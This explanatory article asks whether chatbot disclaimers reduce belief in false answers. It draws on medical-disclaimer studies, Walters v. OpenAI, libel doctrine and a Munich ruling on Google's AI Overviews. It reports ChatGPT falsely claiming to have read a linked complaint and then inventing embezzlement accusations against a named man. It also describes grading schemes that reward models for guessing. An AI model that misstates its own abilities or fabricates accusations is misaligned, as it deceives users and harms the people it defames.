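# Do disclaimers on chatbot answers change how much people believe false claims?

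## What chatbot disclaimers say and what they are meant to do

A chatbot disclaimer is a notice that a chatbot's answers may be wrong. OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini), Microsoft (Copilot) and Anthropic (Claude) put such notices in their terms of use, on their help pages and often on the chat screen. Chatbots also sometimes add a caution inside an answer. Disclaimers exist because language models, the programs that write a chatbot's answers, sometimes produce false statements that read just like true ones. Disclaimers also matter legally. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case, a US court held that a warned reader could not reasonably take a false answer as fact. That holding rests on an assumption about how people read, which researchers can test.

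### Why language models produce fluent false statements

A language model learns from a huge body of text to predict what comes next, and it writes an answer by making that prediction repeatedly. If a fact appears often in the training text, the most likely continuation is usually true. If the fact is rare, such as an obscure person's birthday, many continuations look about equally plausible, and the model may still write one of them in a fluent sentence. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for plausible output that is false or that its source does not support. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) traces the problem to translation and summarisation programs that predate chatbots and also wrote fluent sentences with no basis in their source text.

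*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that some false answers have a statistical cause, since a model that cannot separate false statements from facts will generate some of the false ones. It attributes the problem's persistence to grading. Most of the standard tests developers use to compare models give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so tuning a model for high scores trains it to guess.

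A chatbot words its guesses as confidently as the rest of its answers. OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* states that "Confidence isn't reliability." Links to sources only partly help. OpenAI's *A family guide to help teens use AI responsibly* lists misquoting and misreading among the errors that ChatGPT can make even when it cites a page.

### Where the warnings stand and how companies word them

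The longest disclaimers are in the terms of use. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), users agree not to treat output "as a sole source of truth or factual information", to evaluate it before using or sharing it, and to accept that any use is at their "sole risk". Microsoft (2025) went further in its terms for Copilot, stating that "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only." After users spotted that sentence, Microsoft conceded that it needed updating, as ITPro reported in *'That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today'*.

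Far more people see the fixed disclaimer on the chat screen. Inside Telecom's *How to Correct ChatGPT When It's Wrong* quotes ChatGPT's as "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info". Gemini's is "Gemini can make mistakes, so double-check it", a footnote that stays in place throughout a conversation, according to BGR's *3 Uncomfortable Truths About Using Google Gemini*. The help pages repeat the message at more length. Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What's going on?*, for instance, advises users not to rely on Claude as a "singular source of truth" and to scrutinise high-stakes advice. These general warnings are the same for every answer, so users can't tell from them whether a particular answer is wrong.

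The model writes the caveats inside an answer, and unlike the standing line, they appear in only some answers. A typical one, from a study of hip X-rays, begins "As an AI, I cannot provide a medical diagnosis." Readers might well take such a caveat as a sign that the answer is riskier than most, but the little evidence on whether it is one is discouraging. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* (2025) gave two models ten fictional eye emergencies and compared, for each case, how often the answers were potentially harmful with how often they carried a disclaimer. For DeepSeek R1, the two had almost no linear relation. Ten cases is a small sample, but in it that model's disclaimers were in effect general warnings, like the standing line.

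Some notices only identify the speaker as an AI, such as the "AI Overview" heading that Google puts on the AI-written summaries above its search results. A label like this contains no statement about accuracy, so any effect it has must come from what the reader already thinks of AI. It may still affect how people judge an answer. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people judged identical medical advice more critically under an AI label than under a human expert's name.

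A claim-level warning marks one statement in an answer as doubtful, as in "I am not sure of the year." The model can write this kind of hedge itself, or the product can add a separate signal. For example, Google has offered a button in Gemini that, when the user presses it, runs a web search on the statements in an answer. Gemini then highlights a statement in green if the search found similar content and in orange if it found content that probably differs.

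### Informing, changing behaviour and limiting liability

A company may want a disclaimer to tell readers that an answer can be false. It may want readers to act differently, such as by giving the claim less weight, looking it up elsewhere or seeing a doctor. Or it may want protection if someone sues. People tend to treat these aims as one, but a disclaimer that achieves one can fail at the others. For example, someone can know that ChatGPT makes mistakes and still repeat what it wrote about a neighbour.

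Limiting liability is the easiest of the three purposes to separate from the others, because a contract term can apply even if nobody reads it. OpenAI's terms treat use of the service as agreement to them, and Microsoft's cover even people who use Copilot without logging in. Neither company makes its protection conditional on users opening the terms. OpenAI also limits its liability to each user to $100 or the fees they paid in the past twelve months, whichever is greater, as far as the law permits.

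OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* also contain the passage on accuracy, including the advice against relying on output as a sole source of truth, but their liability clause is different. The $100 cap applies only to business use, and OpenAI accepts responsibility to consumers for losses that its own breach causes or that were reasonably foreseeable when the contract began. Consumers in Lyon and Chicago therefore get the same warning but have very different rights, so the extent to which OpenAI limits its liability doesn't show how well it has warned them.

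Designers usually intend disclaimers to change users' behaviour. Microsoft, which called Copilot entertainment in its terms, also publishes design guidelines for AI products. Two of the worked examples, *Hugging Chat* and *Google Gemini*, are chatbots with a standing disclaimer. Both entries present the disclaimer as a technique that can reduce overreliance, meaning reliance on wrong answers, but they warn that such measures "can backfire" and advise designers to test them with the system's actual users.

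In Andrew Gregory's Guardian article *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* (2026), Pat Pataranutaporn, who studies how people interact with AI at MIT, predicts that disclaimers will "disrupt this automatic trust" and prompt people to engage more critically. Reis and colleagues, who reviewed the research briefly, call it inconclusive. One study they cite suggests that disclaimers alone may hardly affect what users think or do. In another, participants who heard a disclaimer were significantly more likely to contact a health professional.

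### How visible the notices are

A disclaimer can't help readers who don't see it, even if it helps the company. Google had said its AI Overviews would let people know when to seek expert advice or verify what they read, but Gregory's article reported that the Guardian found no such disclaimer on the medical summaries as initially displayed. Users had to click "Show more" and go to the end of the longer text to find it, in a smaller, lighter font, according to the Irish Examiner's reprint. The notice advised consulting a professional for a diagnosis and added that "AI responses may include mistakes". Google did not dispute the placement, according to a summary of the Guardian's report. A spokesperson said the Overviews often recommend medical attention within the summary itself when appropriate.

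Google had tested a more prominent notice a few months earlier. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Notice* (2025) reports that in April 2025 the Overviews had a small "Check important info" at the bottom, and that in November Google tested a much larger notice, also at the bottom, that suggested checking in several places.

Caveats inside medical answers have drawn more attention, mostly because of James O'Donnell's article *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*. The article reports on a study by Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*. They collected 500 medical questions that people type into search engines, 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 photographs of skin conditions. Between February and April 2025 they submitted each item three times to models from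 OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, and also gave the text questions to DeepSeek's models. They then searched the answers for an explicit statement that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice.

For the text questions, the share of answers with such a statement fell steadily with the model's year of release:

| Release year | Answers with a medical disclaimer | Models behind the figure |
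|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% | GPT-3.5 Turbo only |
| 2023 | 12.4% | GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Grok Beta |
| 2024 | 7.5% | Models including Gemini 1.5 Flash (57.2%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2.5%) |
| 2025 | 0.97% | GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 (none), Gemini 2.0 Flash (2.1%), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (1.8%) |

Medical disclaimers did become less common, but the years in the comparison are the models' release dates. All the testing took place in 2025, so the figures compare older models with newer ones and do not record what users saw in 2022. The starting figure also comes from a single model, and mental health accounted for most of its overall disclaimer rate, with disclaimers on 80.7% of answers. Even this model included them on only 0.3% of answers about medication safety and drug interactions, where a wrong answer can poison someone.

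Sharma and colleagues report that the average share of image answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6% for the 2023 models to 1.05% for the 2025 models. The second figure is hard to reconcile with their results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four 2025 models, which added disclaimers to 68.8% of its chest X-ray answers and more than a quarter of its answers on mammograms and skin. A plain average of the four models is roughly 10%. OpenAI's rate clearly fell, from 34% of mammogram answers for GPT-4 Turbo to none for GPT-4.5, but about 1% is not a reliable figure for image answers across the industry.

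The definition of a disclaimer matters even more. Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor, but Reis and colleagues did. In July 2025, Reis and colleagues sent 227 real patients' queries to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3, and rated each answer on a five-step scale from no disclaimer to an urgent referral. Of the 908 answers, 97% advised seeing a professional, at least if symptoms persisted or got worse. Grok 3, which was in both studies, gave no disclaimers by Sharma and colleagues' count, but 89% of its answers in the Reis study contained an explicit or urgent referral. The queries also differed, since Reis and colleagues had selected people with undiagnosed symptoms, for whom "see a doctor" is often the right answer. That advice leaves open whether the rest of the answer is true, so a reader can follow it and still believe a false explanation of their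 symptoms.

Later studies do not show a continued decline. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* (2026) tested newer models on low back pain and found health disclaimers in 82.8% of answers to text questions, including every answer from ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. When the questions came with images, the overall rate was 28%, and those two models included no disclaimers, though there were only five such questions. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), the hip X-ray study, found disclaimers in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers, whereas Sharma and colleagues had measured rates as low as 1 to 2% on chest X-rays for OpenAI's late-2024 models, including GPT-4o. The rate evidently depends heavily on the task, the prompt and the definition of a disclaimer, so confirming that a particular user saw one requires checking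 the actual conversation.

It is unclear why companies would let the disclaimers lapse, since they do not publish the relevant training decisions. Pataranutaporn suggested to O'Donnell that the motive could be commercial, because without disclaimers people worry less about false medical advice and use the product more. Sharma and colleagues found that models that read the images more accurately tended to add fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64), which would also fit a more innocent explanation, that developers judged the disclaimers less necessary.

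All of these tests of medical answers examined only text that the model writes. Sharma's team and Reis's team both used programming interfaces, which return answers without the chat screen, so their figures don't cover the fixed warning shown on that screen. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in August 2025 that OpenAI would "continue to advise users to double-check the answers" until its models were provably more reliable than human experts in every field, the Free Press Journal reported. ChatGPT and Gemini may or may not include a caveat within an answer, but they more reliably show a short warning at the edge of the screen, with the same wording whether the answer is true or false.

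Experiments can test whether the disclaimer helps readers. Two groups read the same false answer, one with the disclaimer on the screen and one without. The disclaimer helps if the group that saw it believes the false claim less, and by enough to matter.

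## What the court assumed in Walters v. OpenAI

Mark Walters, a radio host and gun-rights advocate, sued OpenAI in June 2023 over a ChatGPT answer that invented an embezzlement case against him. He lost on 19 May 2025. *Defamation in the AI Age* (Lambert, 2025) calls the ruling the first known thoroughly reasoned US decision on defamation by AI. The judge relied on OpenAI's disclaimers, but she also had other reasons to rule against Walters, and the man who read the answer was far from an ordinary user.

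### What a libel plaintiff has to prove

Defamation is a false statement that damages someone's reputation, and libel is its written form. Walters (2025), in *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, lists four elements of libel in Georgia, where he sued. The statement must be false and defamatory. The defendant must have communicated it to someone other than the plaintiff, without a legal privilege to do so. The defendant must have been at fault. The statement must also have caused a specific loss, unless the law does not require proof of loss for that kind of statement, such as an accusation of crime.

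How much fault the plaintiff must prove depends on who the plaintiff is. A private person has to show at least negligence, meaning that the publisher took less care than a reasonable publisher would have. A public figure has to prove "actual malice" with clear and convincing evidence. Actual malice means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, and it doesn't require spite.

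Disclaimers are mainly relevant to whether the statement has a defamatory meaning, that is, whether a reader could understand it as asserting damaging facts about the plaintiff. The Georgia test, quoted in Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), is whether the words could be "reasonably understood as describing actual facts about the plaintiff". Courts apply it by imagining a reasonable reader who sees the words in context. *Suing OpenAI for ChatGPT-Produced Defamation* (Calvert, 2025) gives the example of a parody advertisement in Hustler magazine suggesting that the preacher Jerry Falwell preached drunk and had had sex with his mother in an outhouse. Falwell lost his libel claim because the jury concluded that no reasonable reader would take the parody as fact.

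A label alone doesn't determine whether a statement is libellous. Walters's brief cites a Georgia decision, *Smith v. Stewart*, under which a book that its publisher calls a novel can still be libellous if readers could reasonably take the damaging parts as facts about a real person.

OpenAI asked for summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute and the law favours one side. For OpenAI to win at that stage on what ChatGPT's answer meant, the judge had to conclude that no reasonable jury could find that the answer conveyed facts about Walters. Showing that most warned readers would probably doubt the answer was not enough.

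### What Riehl asked and what he saw

Frederick Riehl, who read the answer, was the editor of AmmoLand.com, a gun-rights news site. He had been friends with Walters for more than a decade and sat on the board of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group for which Walters acted as a spokesman. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) reconstructs Riehl's conversation with ChatGPT from the logs and his sworn testimony.

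On 3 May 2023, the foundation sued Robert Ferguson, the attorney general of Washington State, and sent Riehl a press release with a link to the complaint. Riehl had used ChatGPT since January, partly to draft articles, and knew that it sometimes gave "flat-out fictional" answers. That day he bought a subscription and agreed to OpenAI's terms of use for the second time. The terms warned that output might not "accurately reflect real people, places, or facts". He had also received a warning when he signed up or logged in, and another appeared under the text box throughout the conversation: "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts." These were all general warnings, but they were more specific than today's "ChatGPT can make mistakes" because they mentioned people.

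Riehl first pasted sections of the complaint into ChatGPT, which summarised them accurately. He then opened a new chat, pasted only the link and asked for a list of the accusations. ChatGPT replied that it could not access the internet or read documents, and suggested consulting a lawyer. When Riehl entered the link again, ChatGPT apologised, wrote that it had reviewed the document, and produced a summary accusing an unnamed treasurer and chief financial officer of the foundation of embezzling money, an accusation which the real complaint did not contain.

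Riehl could tell that the summary was wrong, but he asked once more whether ChatGPT could read the link. It answered yes and now named Mark Walters as the defendant. When Riehl asked for the paragraph about Walters, ChatGPT supplied one. According to Walters's brief, it eventually produced the full text of a complaint in a nonexistent case, *Gottlieb v. Walters*. In this version, Walters had spent the foundation's money on himself and manipulated its bank statements to hide the spending.

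Riehl searched online for the accusations and found none. He looked up the case number from ChatGPT and found that it belonged to an unrelated case. When he asked ChatGPT for news reports, its response cited a knowledge cutoff of September 2021. He then called Alan Gottlieb, the head of the foundation, who was supposedly suing Walters. Gottlieb told him that the story was "completely made up, crazy, never happened". By most accounts, Riehl had established within about 90 minutes that the claim was false. He never published it. The next day he and Walters entered the same prompts again and couldn't reproduce the error.

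The two sides disagreed about what Riehl believed during those 90 minutes. OpenAI quoted his testimony that he "knew something was off" and could "not trust ChatGPT, obviously". He knew that Walters had never been the foundation's treasurer or handled its finances. But Walters's lawyer cited other passages in the same testimony, where Riehl called the output "very convincing" and said, "I'm clearly suspecting Mark Walters at this point". His business partner had agreed that the accusations could be true, and Riehl testified that he did not know they were false until he spoke to Gottlieb. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that Riehl had at one point suspected that ChatGPT had found a different lawsuit in non-public files and was describing that one.

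These accounts are more compatible than either side claimed, because a reader can doubt a claim about someone and still become suspicious of them. Riehl recognised that the answer might be wrong and needed checking, but he also began to suspect his friend.

### Three grounds, each sufficient

In January 2024, the Superior Court of Gwinnett County refused to dismiss the case, without giving reasons (*Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint*, 2024). After both sides had gathered evidence, Judge Tracie Cason of the same court granted OpenAI summary judgment on three independent grounds.

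Judge Cason held that the answer had no defamatory meaning. Eric Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes her as writing that "a reasonable reader in Riehl's position" could not have concluded that the output communicated "actual facts". She described this reader as someone who knew from experience that ChatGPT produced fictions and who had received repeated disclaimers. Such a person, she wrote, would not have believed the claim about Walters "without attempting to verify it". AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) reports that she also pointed to ChatGPT's statements that it couldn't open the link and had no information from the period of the lawsuit. Separately, she found that Riehl himself had not believed the accusation.

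The judge also held that Walters had not shown fault. He offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently, so his negligence claim failed. She classed him as a public figure for this dispute, so he also had to prove actual malice. He had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew this particular answer would probably be false.

Finally, Walters could not recover damages. He had conceded under oath that the answer had not harmed him. He could not get punitive damages, which punish the defendant, because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction. The law sometimes presumes harm from an accusation of crime, but Cason held that his admission rebutted that presumption. She added that, because the statement touched on a matter of public concern, he would have needed to prove actual malice here too.

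Cason wrote that the finding on meaning "alone is sufficient to require summary judgment in favor of OpenAI", according to Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* (2025). The other two grounds were also sufficient. If OpenAI had never shown Riehl a disclaimer, Walters would almost certainly still have lost, because he would have had no damages and no evidence of how a careful publisher behaves.

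Disclaimers helped OpenAI on fault as well as on meaning. Cason counted its "robust and recurrent warnings to users about the possibility of hallucinations" as part of the reasonable care it had taken. This test is much less demanding, because a company can show care by posting a sensible warning whether or not it changes what anyone believes. The finding on meaning depends on how the reader understands the chatbot's answer.

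### A narrow and a broad reading

On a narrow reading, the ruling depends on Riehl's particular circumstances. He had seen ChatGPT invent things before, he had the real complaint, and as a board member he knew that part of the story was impossible. ChatGPT had also told him that it couldn't open the link. According to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator isn't liable for embezzlement hallucinations that journalist didn't publish*, an expert for OpenAI testified that the output contained "clear warnings, contradictions and other red flags". Someone who asks ChatGPT about a prospective tenant may have only the disclaimer at the bottom of the screen.

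On a broad reading of the ruling, a disclaimer at the bottom of the screen is enough to keep a chatbot's answer from being defamatory, because a warned reader can't reasonably take any such answer as fact. OpenAI came close to arguing this in its brief, which stated that, given the warnings throughout the site, "no reasonable person" could interpret the output as describing facts about Walters. Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI* describes a more general argument from OpenAI, that answers are "probabilistic" and so can never count as fact. Some lawyers have also read the ruling broadly. The law firm Benesch, for example, summarised it as holding that the output had no defamatory meaning because OpenAI explicitly warns users that outputs may be inaccurate.

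The broad reading would have large consequences. Before the ruling, Calvert wrote that if judges accepted OpenAI's argument, nobody could win a defamation suit against an AI company that gave its users enough warnings. Goldman wrote afterwards that this whole kind of lawsuit is "moot" if disclaimers are enough to defeat liability.

Cason's wording fits the narrow reading better. The phrase "in Riehl's position" would be unnecessary if every warned reader were in the same position, and she relied on his past experience as well as the disclaimers. Quinn Emanuel (2026), another law firm, likewise wrote that the decision reassures developers "but on narrow grounds". Lambert lists questions the decision leaves open, including what happens if many people receive the false answer, a recipient believes it, or the victim can point to a real financial loss. The decision also comes from a single trial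 court, and other courts in the US and abroad can disagree.

Even on the narrow reading, Cason assumed that a reasonable user would try to verify the claim before believing it. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, points out that the more people trust AI, the more likely they are to accept its answers without checking, despite any disclaimers. If so, even a user who knows that chatbots hallucinate may not try to verify the claim.

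### Five links from warning to disbelief

The broad reading describes readers accurately only if a general warning succeeds at each of five steps. If any step fails, the false claim keeps some or all of its effect on what readers believe.

| Link | What has to happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The reader sees the warning. | It is in terms that nobody opens, or the reader no longer looks at that part of the screen. |
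| Understand | The reader realises that a detailed, fluent answer may be entirely invented. | The reader thinks of small slips, such as a wrong date. |
| Apply | The reader connects the warning with this claim. | The reader accepts that chatbots make mistakes but sees no sign of one here. |
| Lower belief | The reader gives the claim less weight than an unwarned reader would. | The reader agrees that the claim might be wrong and believes it just as much. |
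| Lower it far enough | The answer no longer conveys a fact about the person. | The reader has doubts but still treats the accusation as a serious possibility. |

A chain of five links can be weak even when each link looks fairly strong. For illustration, if 90% of the readers who reached each link got past it, only 59% would get past all five.

The first two links clearly held for Riehl, since he acknowledged the warnings and knew that ChatGPT made things up. His case is less encouraging about the third. ChatGPT's statement that it had no internet access was close to a claim-level warning, because it implied that any summary of the linked document would be invented. According to Walters's brief, Riehl read the statement but didn't believe it, because ChatGPT then wrote convincingly as if it did have access. ChatGPT mentioned its September 2021 cutoff only after it had accused Walters. Walters's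 lawyer argued that the cutoff was irrelevant because the answers by then concerned *Gottlieb v. Walters*, and the date of the complaint against Ferguson had no bearing on whether that other case existed.

The fourth link is discounting, which researchers can measure: people give a claim less weight because of a warning about its source. Some arithmetic shows why a discount may not be enough, though people often assume that any discount is.

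Suppose a reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a particular named person has been accused of embezzlement, then asks a chatbot, which answers that the person has. How much this should change the reader's mind depends on how much more often the chatbot would give that answer about someone who had been accused than about someone who hadn't. If the reader thinks it would do so for half of the people who had been accused and 1 in 1,000 of those who hadn't, the answer is 500 times as likely if the accusation exists. This raises the odds from 1:999 to 500:999, a probability of about 33%.

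Now add a warning, and suppose that it works well enough to make the reader think false accusations are twice as common, at 2 in 1,000. That halves the weight of the answer, from 500 to 250:

| | Odds that the person was accused | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| After the answer, no warning | 500 to 999 | 33% |
| After the answer, with the warning | 250 to 999 | 20% |

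This warning is effective by most standards, since it has halved the evidential weight of the answer. But the reader now thinks there is a one in five chance that the person was accused of embezzlement, which is 200 times what they thought before asking and high enough that few employers would hire the person as a bookkeeper.

To bring the probability down to 1%, the warning would have to cut the multiplier from 500 to about 10. In this example, the reader would have to think that the chatbot falsely accuses one in 20 innocent people it is asked about. A line such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" gives readers no reason to assume an error rate that high.

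Riehl, however, did have reasons to doubt the summary. If ChatGPT cannot open a document, its summary of that document is a guess, and a guess is barely more likely to name Walters if he is the defendant than if he isn't. A reader who accepted that would put the multiplier close to one and believe the claim about as much as they did before reading the summary. The warning signs in the conversation could therefore justify more disbelief than the standing disclaimer could, which is another reason to prefer the narrow reading.

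### Why doubtful rumours can still defame

Libel law has no rule for how low belief must fall before an answer stops conveying a fact. There is a serious argument that belief is the wrong thing to look at, because a reader can think a claim has only a 20% or even a 2% chance of being true and still understand exactly what it asserts.

In a January 2025 brief, Walters argued that libel law would be very different if a few disclaimers were enough to avoid liability. The brief compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who begins, "I don't know if this is true or not, but", a comparison reported in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*.

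*Large Libel Models*, by the law professor Eugene Volokh, had set out the legal basis for this view. A newspaper that reports that John Smith is a child molester can't escape liability by adding that the report might be inaccurate, and a general notice on the front page that the paper sometimes gets things wrong is even less of a defence. Someone who passes on a slander is generally as liable as the person who started it, even if they identify it as a rumour. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, people who repeat a libel can be liable even if they expressly say they don't believe it.

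Volokh argues that the exceptions confirm the rule, because the law would not need these privileges if admitting uncertainty were already a defence. For instance, the law lets someone warn a friend about a rumour that the friend's employee is a thief. Some courts also protect even-handed reports of serious charges that a prominent, responsible organisation makes against a public figure.

In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the US Supreme Court considered a newspaper column that implied a school wrestling coach had lied under oath. The Court held that changing "Jones is a liar" to "In my opinion, Jones is a liar" does not remove the factual implication. The decision concerned opinions, not warnings about error, but the reasoning is similar. Adding "ChatGPT can make mistakes" beneath an accusation of embezzlement doesn't obviously remove the factual implication either.

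If anything, a chatbot's standing disclaimer is weaker than the gossip's, because "I don't know if this is true" warns about a specific claim, while the line under the text box is general. In the Technology Policy Institute interview *Large Libel Models*, Volokh adds that calling something a rumour is an especially poor excuse if the speaker made the rumour up.

A warning that a text is fiction is different, because fiction isn't presented as fact. Volokh accepts that a chatbot company could protect itself by labeling its answers as fiction, but he thinks this would be bad for business because the companies advertise their products as generally reliable. Microsoft came close to such a disclaimer when it described Copilot as entertainment.

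Blaming the reader for being gullible doesn't help much either. Volokh's *Defamation, Responsibility, and Third Parties* gives the example of an unreliable gossip paper that prints a rumour about a doctor, whose patients then leave. The patients may have been foolish to believe it, but the doctor can still sue the paper. A publisher avoids liability only if a reasonable reader wouldn't see a factual assertion at all, as with a parody. A court could still decide that reasonable people ought to disregard chatbot answers, whatever real people do. But that would be a rule about who should bear the loss, and it would need a different justification from a prediction about how warned readers behave.

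### OpenAI's reply and the worry about strict liability

OpenAI argued in its November 2024 brief that courts "must give weight to cautionary terms", and cited four decisions in which cautious wording had helped the defendant. Walters replied that none of the four involved a generic disclaimer attached to a statement of fact. In one, a company had given its opinion of an opponent's lawsuit. In another, a consumer organisation had only advised caution about a charity. The two sides also disagreed about *Eros v. Mangrove Partners*. OpenAI said it was decided partly on a disclaimer about the accuracy of everything in a report, which would make it a fairly close match, while Walters said it was about a prediction that an audit "should prove" fraud.

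In its other, stronger reply, OpenAI cited decisions, including two from Georgia, in which a statement was not defamatory because nobody who received it believed it. These decisions are compatible with the *Restatement* rule about rumours, which covers speakers who don't believe what they repeat, because they concern what listeners believe. Given Cason's finding that Riehl never believed the accusation, this argument is a good defence against Walters. But it wouldn't protect OpenAI against a plaintiff whose employer saw the same disclaimer and still believed the same kind of answer.

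Holding AI companies responsible for statements that nobody can check in advance also raises a practical concern. At the hearing, Walters's lawyer argued that "a prudent man" would not release a system that makes up false statements about people. Cason answered that a publisher isn't negligent merely because it knows it can make a mistake. Such a rule, she wrote, "would impose a standard of strict liability, not negligence", meaning liability regardless of how much care the defendant took. Any AI developer operating a model like ChatGPT would then be liable for every damaging error.

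In *Large Libel Models*, Volokh (2023) also acknowledges that liability has drawbacks, since judges and juries without technical training might have to decide which chatbot designs are feasible. He allows that there may be a policy reason to treat a chatbot user who has been warned differently from the reader of a gossip paper, though he doesn't think existing law does so.

This worry is a good reason to keep the requirement of fault, but not to hold that warned readers never take chatbot answers as fact. A court can accept that an answer conveyed a damaging falsehood and still rule for the company because it took reasonable care, or because the plaintiff suffered no harm. The fault requirement has problems too. Goldman notes that OpenAI is so dominant that it more or less sets the industry standard by which courts would judge it. But to decide fault, a court must at least look at what the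 company did to prevent errors. If a disclaimer were enough by itself, a company that had spent years reducing false accusations would have the same defence as one that had only added a line of text, as long as the judge assumed that readers heeded the disclaimer.

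## Whether other courts accept the assumption

In *Walters*, Judge Cason assumed that a warned reader would check a chatbot's answer before believing it. Other courts have given that assumption little support, though most of them were deciding a different question. On 28 May 2026, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ordered Google to stop showing false accusations against two publishers in its AI Overviews, even though Google argued that users know they must check such summaries. Four days later, LG Berlin II (2026), a regional court in Berlin, refused to stop the same feature from naming perfume brands alongside cheap imitations. In July, Judge Adams (2026), in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, let a defamation suit over Google's AI products go ahead in Delaware without yet deciding the effect of the disclaimers. An older Canadian decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), concerned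 a customer who believed an airline's chatbot.

The legal claims differed, so each court asked something different about the user:

| Decision | Legal claim | Question about the user | Outcome for warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LG München I | Injunction to protect a company's reputation | Does the user see the summary as Google's own statement, and does it matter that users know AI makes mistakes? | Knowing that AI makes mistakes did not excuse Google |
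| LG Berlin II | Trademark and unfair competition | Does the user see the brand names as part of Google's own advertising? | Google needed no warning to win, and accuracy was not in dispute |
| Adams | Defamation, before any evidence | Could a third party have taken the output as true? | Undecided |
| *Moffatt* | Negligent misrepresentation | Was it reasonable for the customer to rely on the answer? | No accuracy warning was in dispute |

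### The front-page reader in Munich

One of the Munich publishers runs an online shop called Verlagshaus24. When someone typed that name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche" (scam). In January 2026, the AI Overview for that search began, "Yes, Verlagshaus24 (GeraMont Verlag) is known for dubious business practices", as translated in PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*. It then described subscription traps and frequent name changes, and advised readers on what to do. Google's AI had connected the publishers with unrelated companies. The first source it cited, an article by a law firm, did not mention the publishers.

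The publishers sought only an injunction, an order to stop, and not damages. German law allows an injunction against whoever causes an unlawful injury of this kind, whether or not they were careless, so Google could not use the reasonable-care argument that had helped OpenAI in Georgia. Google also had to show that the most damaging factual claims were true, and it could not.

Most of the judgment is about whether the overview was Google's own statement or only a display of other people's. German courts had held search engines liable for the pages they list only if someone had notified them of an obvious violation. Google argued that sensible users see the links and understand that the content comes from elsewhere. The court disagreed because the overview evaluated its sources in its own words and made claims that none of the linked pages contained. The court added that if Google were not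 responsible for such claims, the publishers would have nobody to sue, since the owners of the linked pages had never made those claims.

At the hearing, Google's lawyers argued that users can compare an overview with its links, and that they generally know they need to because nobody should trust AI-generated information blindly. LG München I accepted that this might be true but held Google liable anyway, because a speaker normally remains responsible for a statement even if further research would disprove it (paragraph 43 of the judgment). Volokh's argument about newspapers leads to a similar result in American law.

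The court supported this with an analogy from press law. German courts recognise a "Titelseitenleser", a reader who glances at the front page of a newspaper and reads no further. If the front page makes a complete claim, the publisher is liable for what that reader takes from it, whatever the article inside adds. Courts have extended the rule to short teasers on websites and in apps. The Munich court held that an AI Overview is also complete in itself. The one in this case contained no sign that it could be read differently or might be unreliable, so users would generally have no reason to check it.

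The court accepts that users know AI-generated text needs checking, but finds that they have no reason to check this text. Both can be true if users' knowledge is only general. Someone can accept that AI summaries are sometimes wrong and still see nothing in a confident answer about a publisher to suggest that it is wrong. In terms of the five links, this reader has understood the warning but not applied it to the claim. Cason expected a reader in Riehl's position to apply it, but Riehl had more information to judge the claim by than a user of Google Search.

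The court's last argument in paragraph 43 is that if everyone regarded AI Overviews as unreliable and had to check every link, the feature would lose much of the usefulness that Google claimed for it. This is a fair criticism of Google, which can't easily argue both that the summaries save people from reading the sources and that people should read them. The argument is weaker as a description of users, because a summary can still save time for someone who checks only the sentence that matters to them.

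The court cited earlier judgments and the wording of the overviews, but no evidence about how people behave. The front-page reader, like the reasonable reader in Georgia, is a legal construct. The main difference is that the front-page reader reads quickly, while the Georgia reader stops to verify. Neither ruling can settle which is closer to most people.

The judgment also leaves open whether a better warning could have made a difference. Users who clicked a three-dot symbol beside the overview saw a box headed "Informationen zur Quelle" (information about the source) with further explanations. The court described this box in the facts but did not mention it in paragraph 43, so it apparently gave no weight to text behind a menu. German courts interpret a statement in the light of circumstances that its audience could recognise, so a visible note that the AI might have confused two companies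 could have changed what the overview meant.

A standing disclaimer such as "AI responses may include mistakes" would probably have helped Google much less, because the court was already willing to assume that users knew this.

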